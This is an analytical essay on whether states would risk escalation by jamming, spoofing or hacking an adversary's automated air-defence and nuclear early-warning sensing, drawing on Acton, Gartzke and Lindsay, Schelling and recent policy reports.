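# Attacking an adversary's automated sensing: would states take the escalation risk?

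## What attacking automated sensing means

Many modern weapons find their targets with little human help. A radar or camera collects signals, software turns them into a list of objects with positions and identities, and on some weapons the software then aims and fires. Automated sensing means the sensors and software that together detect, identify and track objects without a person doing each step. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human authorization.

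An opponent facing such a weapon has reason to interfere with its sensing, and armed forces have jammed each other's radars since the Second World War. Interfering with an autonomous weapon is riskier because the weapon can shoot, and the attacker may have no good way to predict whether it will, or at what. If two states are already close to war, a missile fired at the wrong aircraft could start one. Would that uncertainty deter states from interfering?

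Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), cites a survey that counted more than 280 weapon systems with some autonomous capability. Air defence is the classic example, because an incoming missile leaves so little time to react. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less human control* (2021), cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, though by no means all of these systems fire on their own.

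### From sensor to shot

In a battery that guards airspace, for example, the radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. Most echoes come from waves, rain, birds and other things of no interest, so detection software keeps only those that stand out from the background. Tracking software links successive detections into one moving object and estimates its speed, height and heading. Classification software then compares the object with stored descriptions, using its speed, the size of its echo and whether it correctly answers a coded radio query, and gives it a label such as "friendly aircraft", "ballistic missile" or "unknown".

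The system then applies an engagement rule, written in advance, that lists the conditions under which a labelled track counts as a target, such as being a certain type of object in a certain sector and within a certain distance. When a track meets the conditions, the system computes an intercept and, in its fully automatic setting, launches.

Each link in this chain accepts the previous link's output without checking it, so an early mistake can reach the launcher even if every later link works correctly. Leys recounts that in the mid-1950s a US early warning system reported a flock of geese as a Soviet missile launch. Nothing was fired, because people were the last link in the chain.

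Existing systems keep the chain manageable by keeping the task narrow. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a briefing from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes older defensive weapons as mostly fixed in place, with the operator nearby and a fixed "target profile" that limits what they can engage. One of the better-known examples, the Phalanx gun on British naval vessels, can reportedly track six targets at once. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the behaviour of such systems largely predictable because they have specific target sets and typically work in uncluttered surroundings. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can add clutter.

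A person may intervene at three points. Before the battery is activated, commanders choose its mode, sector and engagement rules, and they can change the rules later. Between the label and the launch, an operator may have to approve each shot. A battery that waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Once the rule has selected a target, an operator who is watching may still be able to abort.

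That last arrangement is called "human on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of a weapon "out of the loop" as one that selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction". The official US definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers both kinds, so a person may still be watching an "autonomous" weapon.

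The power to abort is a weak check when a supervisor has only a few seconds to use it and is in the habit of trusting the machine. The best-documented evidence comes from the US Patriot missile-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets on three occasions. Once the system displayed the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile, the operator had only seconds to override it. Leys reports that a Pentagon review board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the general tendency to surrender judgment to a system "automation bias".

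US policy does not remove the difficulty. A Department of Defense directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify what level is appropriate. An earlier version of the directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which the supervisor has the least time to supervise.

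### Blinding and deceiving

A perception attack is any act meant to reduce what an adversary's automated sensing detects or to cause errors in it. The term covers jamming, false signals, altered objects, corrupted data and intrusion into the software. An attack can blind the sensing by removing information, as when a jammer raises the background noise until real echoes no longer stand out. It can also deceive the software with false information, so that it reports an object that is not there or mislabels a real one.

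The standard example of deceiving automated sensing comes from self-driving cars. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a stop sign altered so that a neural network (software that learns its categories from examples) classifies it as a different sign. The car then does the wrong thing even though nothing in it is broken. The alteration can be too slight for a human observer to notice. The paper distinguishes spoofing, which means sending false data, from "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behavior to trick it into acting in a certain way.

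Some deception happens long before any crisis. Horowitz and colleagues describe data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. They also wrote in 2019 that the altered-input problem had no known solution. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, still lists poisoned training data alongside adversaries who "blind or spoof sensors". She considers these risks similar in kind to existing cyber risks, but with greater consequences because commanders will rely on these systems to see and decide under pressure.

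Intrusion can serve either purpose. It usually depends on an exploit, a way into or around a system, which the attacker loses once the owner finds and fixes the weakness. An exploit can sit unnoticed inside a weapon until the attacker triggers it. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws in general last ten months on average before anyone discovers and patches them. He adds that an intruder has more time if the weapon is out of contact with its operators for long periods.

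The crew will usually notice heavy jamming because the screen fills with noise, and they may then switch to manual control or hold fire. Deception works only while nobody notices it, so the display looks normal and the crew have no reason to use the abort switch.

The line between blinding a sensor and deceiving it is not perfectly clear, though. If interference blocks an airliner's reply to the coded query but leaves its radar echo intact, the attacker has only removed information, yet the battery may now label the airliner "unknown". Blinding one sensor can produce a false picture just as feeding it false data can, and an attacker who thinks of jamming as the mild option could overlook this.

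### What the attacker wants

Perception attacks can serve three aims. An attacker may want its aircraft or missiles to cross the defended area without being detected and fired on. It may want the defender's battery to fire its missiles at a decoy or at something the defender values. Or it may want to provoke a first shot, so that the other side appears to have started the fighting.

Vignard imagines a severe form of misdirection, in which an adversary subverts an autonomous weapon so that it attacks civilians, critical infrastructure or the side that deployed it. Besides suffering any physical damage, the owner might suspend use of the whole class of weapon while investigators worked out whether a malfunction, human error or an attack was the cause. Some attackers could value that loss of trust more than the physical damage.

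Provoking an automated system into firing first might take very little. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches for radar emissions on its own and dives into the source. Leys points out that Hamas could draw a Harpy into shooting first by placing a targeting radar on the roof of a school instead of firing rockets from it. He offers this as a possibility and reports no case of it. The appeal is political, because a public that sees itself as the victim of unlawful violence is, Leys argues, more likely to support war. It is much easier to claim to be the victim when the other side has fired first.

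These aims matter for restraint because they determine whether a launch is a failure or a success for the attacker. An attacker who wants to pass unseen needs the battery not to fire, so not knowing whether it will fire only adds risk. A provocateur wants it to fire, and worries that it won't, or that it will hit someone whose death nobody can blame on the defender alone. Even if unpredictability deters the first attacker, it may therefore do little to deter the second.

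### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one party considers significant. The last part of the definition matters most because the two sides may disagree about where the thresholds are, or may not know until somebody crosses one.

Escalation is deliberate when the actor intends it. In 1917, for example, Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, hoping to starve Britain out of the war and knowing that the United States might enter it.

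Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without realising that the act crosses the other side's threshold. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces under American command advanced into North Korea. Officials in Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent in its army.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. For example, German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, and British bombers raided Berlin the following night. A machine firing in error also counts. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state acts *unintentionally*, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts *unknowingly*.

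A perception attack can involve all three kinds of escalation within minutes. If one state jams a radar as routine harassment and the other takes it for the start of an air raid, the escalation is inadvertent. If the jammed battery then shoots down an aircraft that nobody meant to hit, that escalation is accidental. A government's decision to retaliate is deliberate escalation. If the jamming state had hoped for the shot all along, its own escalation was also deliberate, even though the other side fired by accident.

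### The battery on the coast

Suppose State A and State B both claim a stretch of coast. Tension is high and aircraft from both sides fly near it every day, but nobody has fired. B has placed an autonomous air-defence battery there. Because A's missiles would arrive within moments, B runs the battery in automatic mode, with a crew who can abort. A has found a way to interfere with the battery's sensing. In the basic version of the scenario, A wants to fly past unseen.

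Leys describes a similar case, in which a missile-defence battery near a disputed border mistakes a rival's routine air patrol for an incoming missile during a crisis, before any violence has occurred. The error in his case is an ordinary false alarm, whereas in the coastal case somebody tampers with the sensing on purpose.

If A goes ahead, the battery may stop working. It may keep working but miss A's aircraft, which is what A wants. Or it may fire at one of the patrols or a passing airliner. Bode and Watts examine three airliners that air-defence systems brought down: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. People decided to fire in all three cases, and none is an established case of a perception attack. The cases are evidence that crews and machines together can mistake a passenger jet for a target, but they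 don't show how much more often this would happen under deliberate interference.

The attack is a gamble because A chooses the timing, method and strength of the interference but does not control the reaction, which comes from B's software, then B's crew and finally B's government. Leys writes that it is "impossible to know in advance" how autonomous weapons will play a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses. He concedes that this risks oversimplifying, and it doesn't settle how well A could forecast each step of B's response. But he reasons, sensibly, that no two countries will train their systems in exactly the same way and that rivals do not share their algorithms.

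B's government may not know what happened. Kunertova warns that as military systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from system failure. A might welcome that, since it would face no penalty for an attack that passed for a breakdown. But B could also blame A for a genuine breakdown, or treat a small intrusion as the start of a large one. The stakes would be higher still if the battery's radar also fed B's nuclear early warning, an example of what strategists call entanglement. Neither government could claim that the danger was unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* reported at the time that the US directive of 2012 listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

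There are three main answers to whether a state would attack an adversary's automated sensing. The first is that it would hold back, because a government will not want to be responsible for a reaction it cannot predict or stop. The second is that it would attack anyway, because the advantage of getting past a defence is immediate, while the feared reaction may never come. Vignard quotes a forecast that enemies in war "will likely attempt" to exploit such weaknesses. The third is that the risk is overrated, because governments decide whether an incident becomes a war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, states that "truly inadvertent wars are rare".

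## The debate over hacking nuclear command and early warning

Since the Cold War, strategists have debated taking a similar risk with a more dangerous target, an adversary's nuclear command and early warning systems. These are the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and control its nuclear forces. An attacker who interferes with them might gain a decisive advantage, or might convince a nuclear-armed opponent that a first strike is coming.

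In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen worried that a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces without anyone planning it. Kroenig and Massa (2021) count the book among the most important works on the subject. Two newer arguments apply this worry to the digital age. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton is mainly concerned with attacks that the victim notices and misreads, while in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay worry more about attacks that the victim never notices.

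### Why dual-use systems attract attacks

Many of the systems that warn of a nuclear attack also help to fight conventional wars. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles and direct missile defences towards conventional ones. An enemy that keeps losing conventional missiles to those defences has a good military reason to attack the satellites, even if it does not want a nuclear war.

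Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces or support systems, so that an attack on one can threaten the other. Acton's policy brief *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018), based on his article, gives Russian and Chinese examples too. Russian ground radars that warn of nuclear attack can also track objects in space, which could help Moscow attack American satellites. Radars in China's air-defence system help protect both its nuclear and non-nuclear forces. Analysts know less about these systems than about the American ones, so an attacker may not know everything a given radar does.

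Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that aims at an opponent's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear operations. He expects the risk to grow. Cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles increasingly threaten command and warning systems, and digital equipment has opened those systems to intrusion. All three countries also seem to emphasize such targets more in their plans for conventional war. The United States relies on relatively few, very capable systems, and Acton thinks even limited strikes could damage its ability to monitor a nuclear attack.

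### Acton's three routes to nuclear use

In *crisis instability*, a state fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it acts soon. For example, in a war with China, the United States might destroy air-defence radars so that its aircraft could get through. If those radars also protected China's nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders might suspect that the missiles were next and move their mobile launchers out of their bases to make them harder to find. US leaders might then wonder whether China was getting ready to fire. Acton considers crisis instability the most likely route to escalation when the United States is the attacker.

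In *misinterpreted warning*, the victim mistakes a conventional attack for the first stage of a nuclear one. In Acton's example, Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences intercept them. Moscow then attacks the US early-warning system to get its missiles through. But the same system would help to intercept a small nuclear strike on the American homeland, so Washington may conclude that Russia is clearing the way for one.

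The *damage-limitation window* can arise without that mistake. American nuclear strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, which means locating the enemy's mobile missiles and intercepting any that are launched. Both tasks depend on surveillance and early warning. If China started to disable these systems during a conventional war, Washington might correctly believe that China planned no nuclear strike, but still fear that it would be too late to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. Officials who want to keep the ability to limit damage would then have a reason to act early.

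This route depends on a leader believing that the United States has such an option to lose, whether or not the option would work. Acton agrees that the United States could not disarm Russia or China. But in a preface he added after publication, he argues that it openly plans for these operations and that political leaders may not understand how ineffective they would be.

A nuclear explosion is not the most likely end of any of these sequences. Acton thinks the United States would be more likely to threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to launch conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. If it did use nuclear weapons, he expects a limited strike to scare the opponent into backing down rather than an attempt to disarm it. He also notes that the first Trump administration, in its Nuclear Posture Review, explicitly threatened to consider nuclear use in response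 to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. This is good evidence of what governments can do and have said they might do, but weaker evidence of how leaders would interpret an attack in the middle of a war. Ukraine's strikes on Russian early-warning radars in 2024 are an imperfect test because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

### An advantage that the attacker cannot announce

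In Acton's sequences, the victim knows or suspects that something is happening to its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay think an undiscovered intrusion could be more dangerous, because the victim keeps relying on threats it can no longer carry out.

The argument starts from the fact that nuclear missiles, unlike most weapons, lose little of their effectiveness once the enemy knows about them. States can therefore show off their arsenals, as the Soviet Union did in Red Square, and each side ends up with a fair idea of how much damage a war would do. Hacking depends on weaknesses that the owner has not noticed, so an attacker who describes them in enough detail to be believed also tells the owner what to fix. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A vague threat reveals less, but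 it is hard to believe because anyone could be bluffing.

If an attacker reveals a weakness, the victim cannot credibly promise to leave it unfixed. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that hacking is far better suited to winning a war than to deterring one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could cause a war. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both believe they have an even chance of winning, each expects a war to bring 50 minus 10, or 40. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each more than 40 than by fighting.

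Now A secretly breaks into B's command system and raises its own chance of winning to 90 per cent. A expects 80 from fighting (90 minus 10), so it won't accept less. B doesn't know about the intrusion and still wants at least 40. Together they demand at least 120, but there is only 100 to divide. If A could prove what it had done, B would see that it had nothing to gain from fighting and would settle for 20 or less. But B would also repair its system, and A's chance of winning would fall back to 50 per cent.

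A nuclear war would do far more harm, which leaves more room for a deal. But an attacker that has disabled the other side's nuclear command may believe that few missiles would come back, and so expect less harm to itself. Both sides can then hold firm in a crisis, the attacker because it thinks it is safe and the victim because it thinks its deterrent still works.

What happens next depends on what the victim finds out. Gartzke and Lindsay sort the outcomes as follows:

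| | No intrusion | Successful intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | Higher risk of war, because the two sides disagree about their relative strength |
| The victim detects an intrusion but cannot fix it | The other side can bluff, or the victim may strike before it loses more | The attacker can coerce, or the victim may strike before it loses more |
| The victim detects an intrusion and fixes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

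The left-hand column includes false alarms, which can do harm even when nobody has broken in.

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the most dangerous pairing to be a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The United States is more likely to succeed in breaking in, and it has a strong motive because limiting the damage from a small arsenal is more feasible than from a large one. North Korea, unaware of the intrusion, might then push a crisis further than it otherwise would. An intrusion meant to limit the damage if deterrence fails therefore makes that failure more likely. They think an undetected success is harder to achieve between the United States and Russia, because both have capable defenders.

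### CANOPY WING

Gartzke and Lindsay's historical case is CANOPY WING, a secret American programme for disrupting Soviet military command. The description they quote includes microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit communications and weapons, electronic blocking of communications just before an attack, precision strikes on command bunkers, and computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The programme thus combined blocking information with supplying false information, although the fake voices targeted human listeners.

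They doubt that anyone seriously planned to use these tools alone. A blinded Soviet Union would eventually have recovered, assumed that an attack was coming and tried to get its missiles ready. Its recovery would also have made much American intelligence about its systems obsolete. The United States would have had one chance to use the tools, and would have needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces at the same time. On this reading, a state could use CANOPY WING but could not usefully threaten to do so.

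Documentation of the programme is thin. Gartzke and Lindsay trace it to classified papers that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a NATO source, and call the details "sketchy". Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, also rely on East German intelligence sources and write only that the United States "allegedly" developed the programme in the early 1980s. On a personal blog, Rijmenants (2020) identifies the man who sold the plans as James Hall, an American signals-intelligence analyst who worked in West Berlin.

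The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), a contemporary news item, gives some support. It relayed a report that Hall had ruined a programme for taking advantage of weaknesses in Soviet communications, and put the programme's cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it does not name the programme. The story is hard to check because, after German reunification, the authorities returned to the US National Security Agency almost all of the documents that Hall had sold to East Germany.

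It is reasonable to believe that the United States had an expensive secret programme against Soviet communications and that a spy revealed it. The evidence for details such as the simulated voices is much weaker, and none of these accounts shows that such techniques would have worked. If Hall's programme was CANOPY WING, the case illustrates how quickly such an advantage can be lost.

### Spying or preparing to attack?

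A state that discovers an intruder in its network must work out what the intruder wants. Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* names this problem after the "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive preparations frighten another. Buchanan argues that states break into each other's networks for defensive reasons too, such as learning what attacks a rival is preparing. They also have to start early, because a serious operation takes a long time to set up. But an intruder with enough access to copy information may also be able to do damage, so a cautious victim will assume the worst.

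Suppose American technicians find Chinese software in their early-warning network during a crisis. China may have put it there months ago to learn how well the United States can track its missiles, or may be about to use it to shut the network down. Gartzke and Lindsay note that disruptive attacks use many of the same methods as reconnaissance, and Acton warns that the victim could mistake cyber espionage for a destructive attack. Bombing a radar doesn't create this ambiguity, because states don't bomb radars to gather intelligence.

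Interference with a nuclear power's early warning predates cyber operations. During the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s, officials in Moscow feared an American nuclear attack. A historical study published by the CIA (1997) suggests that they were reacting in part to US-led naval and air operations close to the Soviet Union, including psychological-warfare missions, which used concealment and deception to thwart Soviet early warning. This interference took place in peacetime and probably added to a real fear of attack, although no war followed.

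### Objections and replies

Green and Long argue that a state can reveal some secret capabilities, depending on how unique they are and how easily the opponent could counter them. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, for example, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and changing the Soviet procedures would have been slow and expensive. A state can also reveal what a weapon does while misleading the opponent about how it works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft.

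Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that impressing an opponent in a long peacetime rivalry may be worth some loss of surprise. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, finds reasons to reveal secret capabilities even in a crisis, such as to reduce the risk in a contest of nerves or to make up for battlefield weakness.

These are good reasons to reject a general rule that states never reveal secret weapons, but they are weaker objections to the argument about nuclear command. By Green and Long's own test, CANOPY WING was an "obvious" candidate for concealment, because the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. Gartzke and Lindsay also concede that some intrusions may survive discovery, such as implants in hardware that the victim cannot quickly reach. An attacker could use these to coerce the victim, but only until the victim found a way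 around them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the attacker. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command and covertly controlling it "cannot be overstated". That difficulty makes a perfect undetected intrusion less likely, but attempts are still risky because a clumsy intruder may leave the victim in the middle row of the table, knowing that something is wrong but unable to fix it.

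Researchers disagree about what a victim would do in that position. It might strike before it lost more of its forces, or it might realise that it was weaker than it had thought and look for a compromise. Gartzke and Lindsay consider both plausible, and think the pressure to strike would be particularly intense if the victim had discovered only part of the intrusion. Theory can't settle how frightened people behave, which is one reason researchers have used wargames to study the question.

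The political scientist Joshua Rovner makes a broader objection, arguing from research with Tyler Moore that states conduct cyber operations in public and suffer little blowback. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejects the argument. But Gartzke and Lindsay can agree with Rovner about most cyber operations, because they regard nuclear command as a rare exception. They claim only that hacking it slightly raises a risk that is still minuscule, and they think even this increase matters because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

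Neither argument implies that states would hold back. Gartzke and Lindsay expect a state that believes it can hide the operation to find hacking almost irresistible. Acton worries that nobody in the Pentagon has clear responsibility for the risk of inadvertent escalation, and he hopes that greater awareness would lead to restraint. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov (2017), in *Entanglement*, see a similar problem in Russia and elsewhere, where politicians and military experts underestimate the danger because they assume that escalation would be deliberate. States could not easily rely on formal promises to leave nuclear command alone either, since it is hard to verify that nobody is hacking.

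### Does the argument apply to automated sensing?

Much of this debate applies to the coastal battery. If A has secretly broken into the battery's software, B still believes that its coast is defended and may take a harder line than it would if it knew about the break-in. A can't correct this belief without risking its access to the software. This is a much smaller version of Gartzke and Lindsay's nuclear crisis, in which the victim is also unaware of the hack.

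How long the advantage lasts depends on the method, though. A software flaw may disappear with the next update. B will usually notice jamming once it starts, but A can often use it again anyway. Altered objects that fool a neural network fall somewhere in between. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that making AI systems more robust often reduces their performance, and that fixing one weakness may make others worse. If B cannot easily repair its classifier, A might be able to reveal the attack and still use it, which would make the commitment problem less severe than for an ordinary exploit. But B has other remedies, such as taking the battery out of automatic mode or checking its tracks against a different sensor.

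A's intent is at least as hard to judge. To find out how the battery reacts, A may need to fly close to it, send it unusual signals or look around inside its software. B could reasonably take any of these for the start of a raid.

The largest difference is that a battery in automatic mode may fire before any leader has made a decision or anyone has started to check for a mistake. In Acton's sequences, a government misreads an event and then chooses a response, so it has at least some chance to reconsider. Gartzke and Lindsay recall that someone once loaded a training tape of a nuclear war into the live system at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and that NORAD discovered the mistake and recovered.

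This also complicates the top row of the table, where a victim that has detected nothing is supposed to carry on as before. B's battery could shoot down an airliner while B's government believes that everything is working normally, so A cannot rely on secrecy to prevent a reaction. Acton's remedy of making officials more aware of the danger could help the two governments stay calm afterwards, but it could affect the shot only if it persuaded A not to interfere or B to run the battery differently.

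The stakes are usually lower than in an attack on nuclear systems. B can lose a coastal battery and still be able to retaliate, so it has little reason to fire its other weapons before it loses them too. Any single attack should therefore be less likely to lead to war. But A also has less to fear, and attackers who would refuse one large risk may accept a small one repeatedly. A also gains less, since getting a few aircraft past a radar is worth much less than escaping nuclear retaliation. We therefore can't infer from the nuclear debate alone whether states would be more or less willing to attack a battery.

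Attacking automated sensing is riskier still if the same sensing supports nuclear warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, considers its use in neighbouring systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence networks, "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other sensors and networks feed into them or could. He warns that errors may spread from one system to another, and that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. Saltini fears that tampering with AI-enabled surveillance could create a false impression of an imminent attack.

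Suppose B's coastal radar sends its tracks to a national warning centre as well as to the battery. A feeds the radar false aircraft to distract it from two real ones. The battery's crew see a local raid, but staff at the warning centre, who are already watching for an attack on B's nuclear forces, see what could be the first wave of one. A may not have known that the centre was receiving the data.

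## The case that unpredictable reactions will hold states back

In that example, A did not know who else would see its false aircraft. A more cautious government might leave the radar alone because it can never be sure who will see them, or what B's battery and officers would do next. The view that states will hold back depends on governments being this cautious.

The best argument that unpredictable reactions will hold states back predates autonomous weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling made it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, where he asked how a state can deter an attack when carrying out its threat would also be disastrous for itself.

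### A threat that leaves something to chance

If a government threatens nuclear war over a minor provocation, its opponent has good reason not to believe it. Saying only that it *may* retaliate doesn't help, because the government is then admitting that it could choose not to. Schelling's answer was a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. In one of his examples, a person in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll drown us both". His companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, so his companion has a reason to row.

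Schelling thought the risk of accidents in a crisis could work in the same way. Suppose Soviet leaders noticed that American forces went on alert whenever Moscow acted aggressively, and that forces on alert were more prone to false alarms. Even if Moscow was certain that Washington would never choose to start a war, it might hold back because its aggression raised the risk of an accidental one and stopping would lower that risk.

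He also imagined a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. Every day the wheel has a known chance of setting off total war, and the owner cannot stop it until the adversary gives in. The owner runs the same risk, so the chance has to be small. If a one-in-twenty chance of war fails to frighten the adversary, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

Schelling listed a peacetime Soviet campaign to jam American early-warning and other radar among the actions too minor for massive retaliation. If the United States responded, he wrote, it might consider deliberately creating a small risk of general war that both sides would share.

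### Why an armed machine might deter

B's coastal battery creates this kind of risk even if no one sets out to create it. B could honestly tell A that it does not want to shoot down a patrol aircraft but cannot promise how the battery will react to false signals. A can't dismiss this warning by doubting B's courage, because the risk doesn't depend on it.

Deceiving the battery also makes its behaviour harder to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of autonomous weapons that rely on AI. A deceptive signal deliberately creates an unfamiliar environment. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, accepts that unpredictability alone might deter, since an adversary that cannot tell how a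 weapon will act may be afraid to start a confrontation.

Backing down may also do less damage to a state's reputation when the danger comes from a machine rather than a rival. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies Schelling's black box to AI in nuclear crises. He suggests that a crisis may become less of a test of wills when the danger comes from outside both governments. A could cancel its operation on safety grounds without appearing to give in to B.

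A also has an easier task than the victim of the black box, who must give something up to stop the wheel. A only has to leave the battery's sensors alone. Schelling thought it easier to deter someone from starting than to force them to stop or retreat.

It is less clear that the deterrent would last. Schelling argued that a provocation that passes without a war does not discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. But this assumes that the player knows how many bullets are in the gun. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that a deceived battery fires at the wrong target once in five attempts or once in a hundred. A would put the risk of its first attempt at about 10 per cent. After ten attempts without such a shot, it should think the higher rate much less likely, and its estimate would fall to about 3 per cent. B could restore some of the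 doubt by changing the software, but otherwise A will probably grow less cautious with each safe attempt.

### Three routes from AI failure to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a policy brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a more detailed account of what an attacker has to fear. It is mainly about AI that informs American and Chinese military decisions. Commanders want this AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but relying on it creates a new uncertainty about when it will fail and what will happen if it does.

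Hoffman and Kim describe three routes from such failures to escalation:

- **Accidental escalation** can happen when an operation that uses AI, or interferes with an adversary's AI, causes failures its planners did not foresee. A's false signals might confuse a second battery that receives the same tracks, for example, and that battery might fire.
- **Inadvertent escalation** can happen when AI that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to its task gives leaders bad information. B's commanders might see bombers that aren't there and send fighters to meet them, without realising that A would regard this as an attack.
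- **Deliberate escalation** can happen when a state discovers that someone has tampered with one of its systems. If B's technicians found A's software in one battery, they might stop trusting every battery that ran the same program. If B's leaders also expected war soon, they might decide to use their missiles while they still could.

Deliberate escalation should worry even a very careful attacker, because it doesn't require the battery to fire at anything. A could leave its software unused for months and still cause a crisis when B found it. B would have little reason to panic over a single battery, but the pressure to escalate would grow with the number of weapons that shared the weakness.

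Hoffman and Kim therefore want the United States to commit to restraint in operations that target or use AI when the escalation risks are significant, and to encourage China to take similar precautions. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended. It follows that an attacker can't guarantee how the system will fail either.

This is a good argument that states *should* hold back, but not a prediction that they will. If fear of the danger were already enough to deter governments, there would be less need to ask them for a commitment.

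### Deterring by ambiguity

In her March 2026 report for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity", using an attacker's uncertainty to its advantage. NATO should appear resilient but keep the workings of its sensitive AI systems secret, so that adversaries cannot assess what they would really lose by attacking. It should also warn that deliberate interference with its decision-support systems, which help commanders interpret information and choose between options, could have serious consequences. It should not say exactly where its thresholds are or how it would respond. NATO would also need to be able to tell interference from a technical fault.

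Schelling's argument supports only part of this. An adversary may reasonably fear how a complicated system will behave under attack, because that is partly outside NATO's control. But NATO itself decides whether to retaliate, and Schelling warned that a state that tries to keep its enemy guessing about its own choices may look as if it is bluffing. Kunertova also sensibly wants the allies to agree among themselves on escalation thresholds and response triggers, but the more firmly they settle these, the less of their response they leave to chance.

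Secrecy doesn't necessarily make an attack look more dangerous, either. An adversary that knows nothing about the consequences may underestimate them as easily as overestimate them. Ambiguity is most likely to deter governments that assume the worst, and these may be the least likely to attack anyway.

Secrecy could even encourage intrusion. According to CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, no known defence protects a machine-learning system against every possible attack. A state that expects an attack soon may therefore defend itself best by breaking into the adversary's networks to find out how it plans to attack. If A and B both keep their methods secret, A has a reason to break into B's networks to study the battery, and B has a reason to break into A's to learn how A plans to deceive it.

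### Would the attacker know of the danger and suffer from it?

*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets out the usual conditions for deterrence. Both sides must be rational enough for threats to influence them. The adversary must believe that the defender is able and willing to punish it or defeat its aims. The adversary must also understand the threat and trust that the defender will not carry it out if the adversary complies.

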